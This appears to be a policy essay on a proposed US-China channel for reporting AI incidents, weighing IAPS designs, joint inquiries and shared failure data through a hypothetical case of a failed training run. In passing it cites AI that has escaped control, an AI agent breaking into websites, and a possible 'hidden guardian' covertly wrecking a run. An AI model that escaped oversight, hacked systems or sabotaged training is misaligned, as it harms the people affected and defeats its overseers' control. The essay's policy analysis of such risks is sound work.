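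The announcement left most practical questions open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report from late September, notes that the two sides had set no starting date, had not listed the incidents that would justify using the channel and had not agreed on what each would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He expects that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would probably qualify.

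Bessent returned to the subject in a speech on 10 November, saying the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

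It is unclear whether the dialogue has formally met or whether anyone can use the channel yet. Relations were also strained. The same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* also describes the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

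### Whether the channel would cover a failed training run

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published the most detailed design for such a channel before the September announcement. They want civilian agencies to run it, because military links are more likely to break down in a political dispute. They also want both sides to use it regularly so that it works in an emergency. Participation would be voluntary. The channel would carry technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, stolen models and AI that has escaped control.

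Their design would probably exclude Ardia's failure. They define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response, and they leave out gradual losses of performance. A model that collapses inside its own data centre endangers nobody. They also say that governments should not use the channel for attribution and should handle attacks by states elsewhere. These limits are reasonable, since a channel that carried accusations might soon stop working. But Ardia would need other help to decide whether Belmark was guilty.

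### Joint inquiries and shared failure data

A second IAPS proposal comes closer to what Ardia needs. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body through which the United States and China would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, notify each other of incidents and review them together. They base it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that the two countries can keep such talks going if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

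A joint review of a lost training run would have to protect Ardia's secrets. Ardia and Belmark could agree on a laboratory that would test suspect chips without seeing the model or its logs. If the laboratory found a hardware fault, both governments could accept the result, which would avoid a dispute like the one that followed the separate inquiries into the *Maine*. But if it found nothing wrong, Ardia might become more suspicious, and Belmark would have to weigh that risk before agreeing to take part.

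China and the United States could also run joint crisis simulations, which Crisis Group suggests might help each understand what could cause the other to escalate. If a simulation began with an unexplained failure, ministers would see how quickly they came to blame each other, while it would do no harm.

Sharing failure data before anything went wrong would help, because Ardia's suspicion depends heavily on how often it expects accidents to go unexplained. One country may have too few large training runs to estimate this rate well, so Ardia could improve its estimate by adding Belmark's records. The two states could exchange totals without describing their models. But a state that planned sabotage would have a reason to exaggerate its own accidents, so Ardia should trust Belmark's figures more if they roughly matched those of private companies.

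Shared records would also give both states their best chance of noticing a hidden guardian, but failure totals alone would not be enough. The states would also have to tell each other how far each model had got when it failed, which is the information rivals in a race most want to hide.
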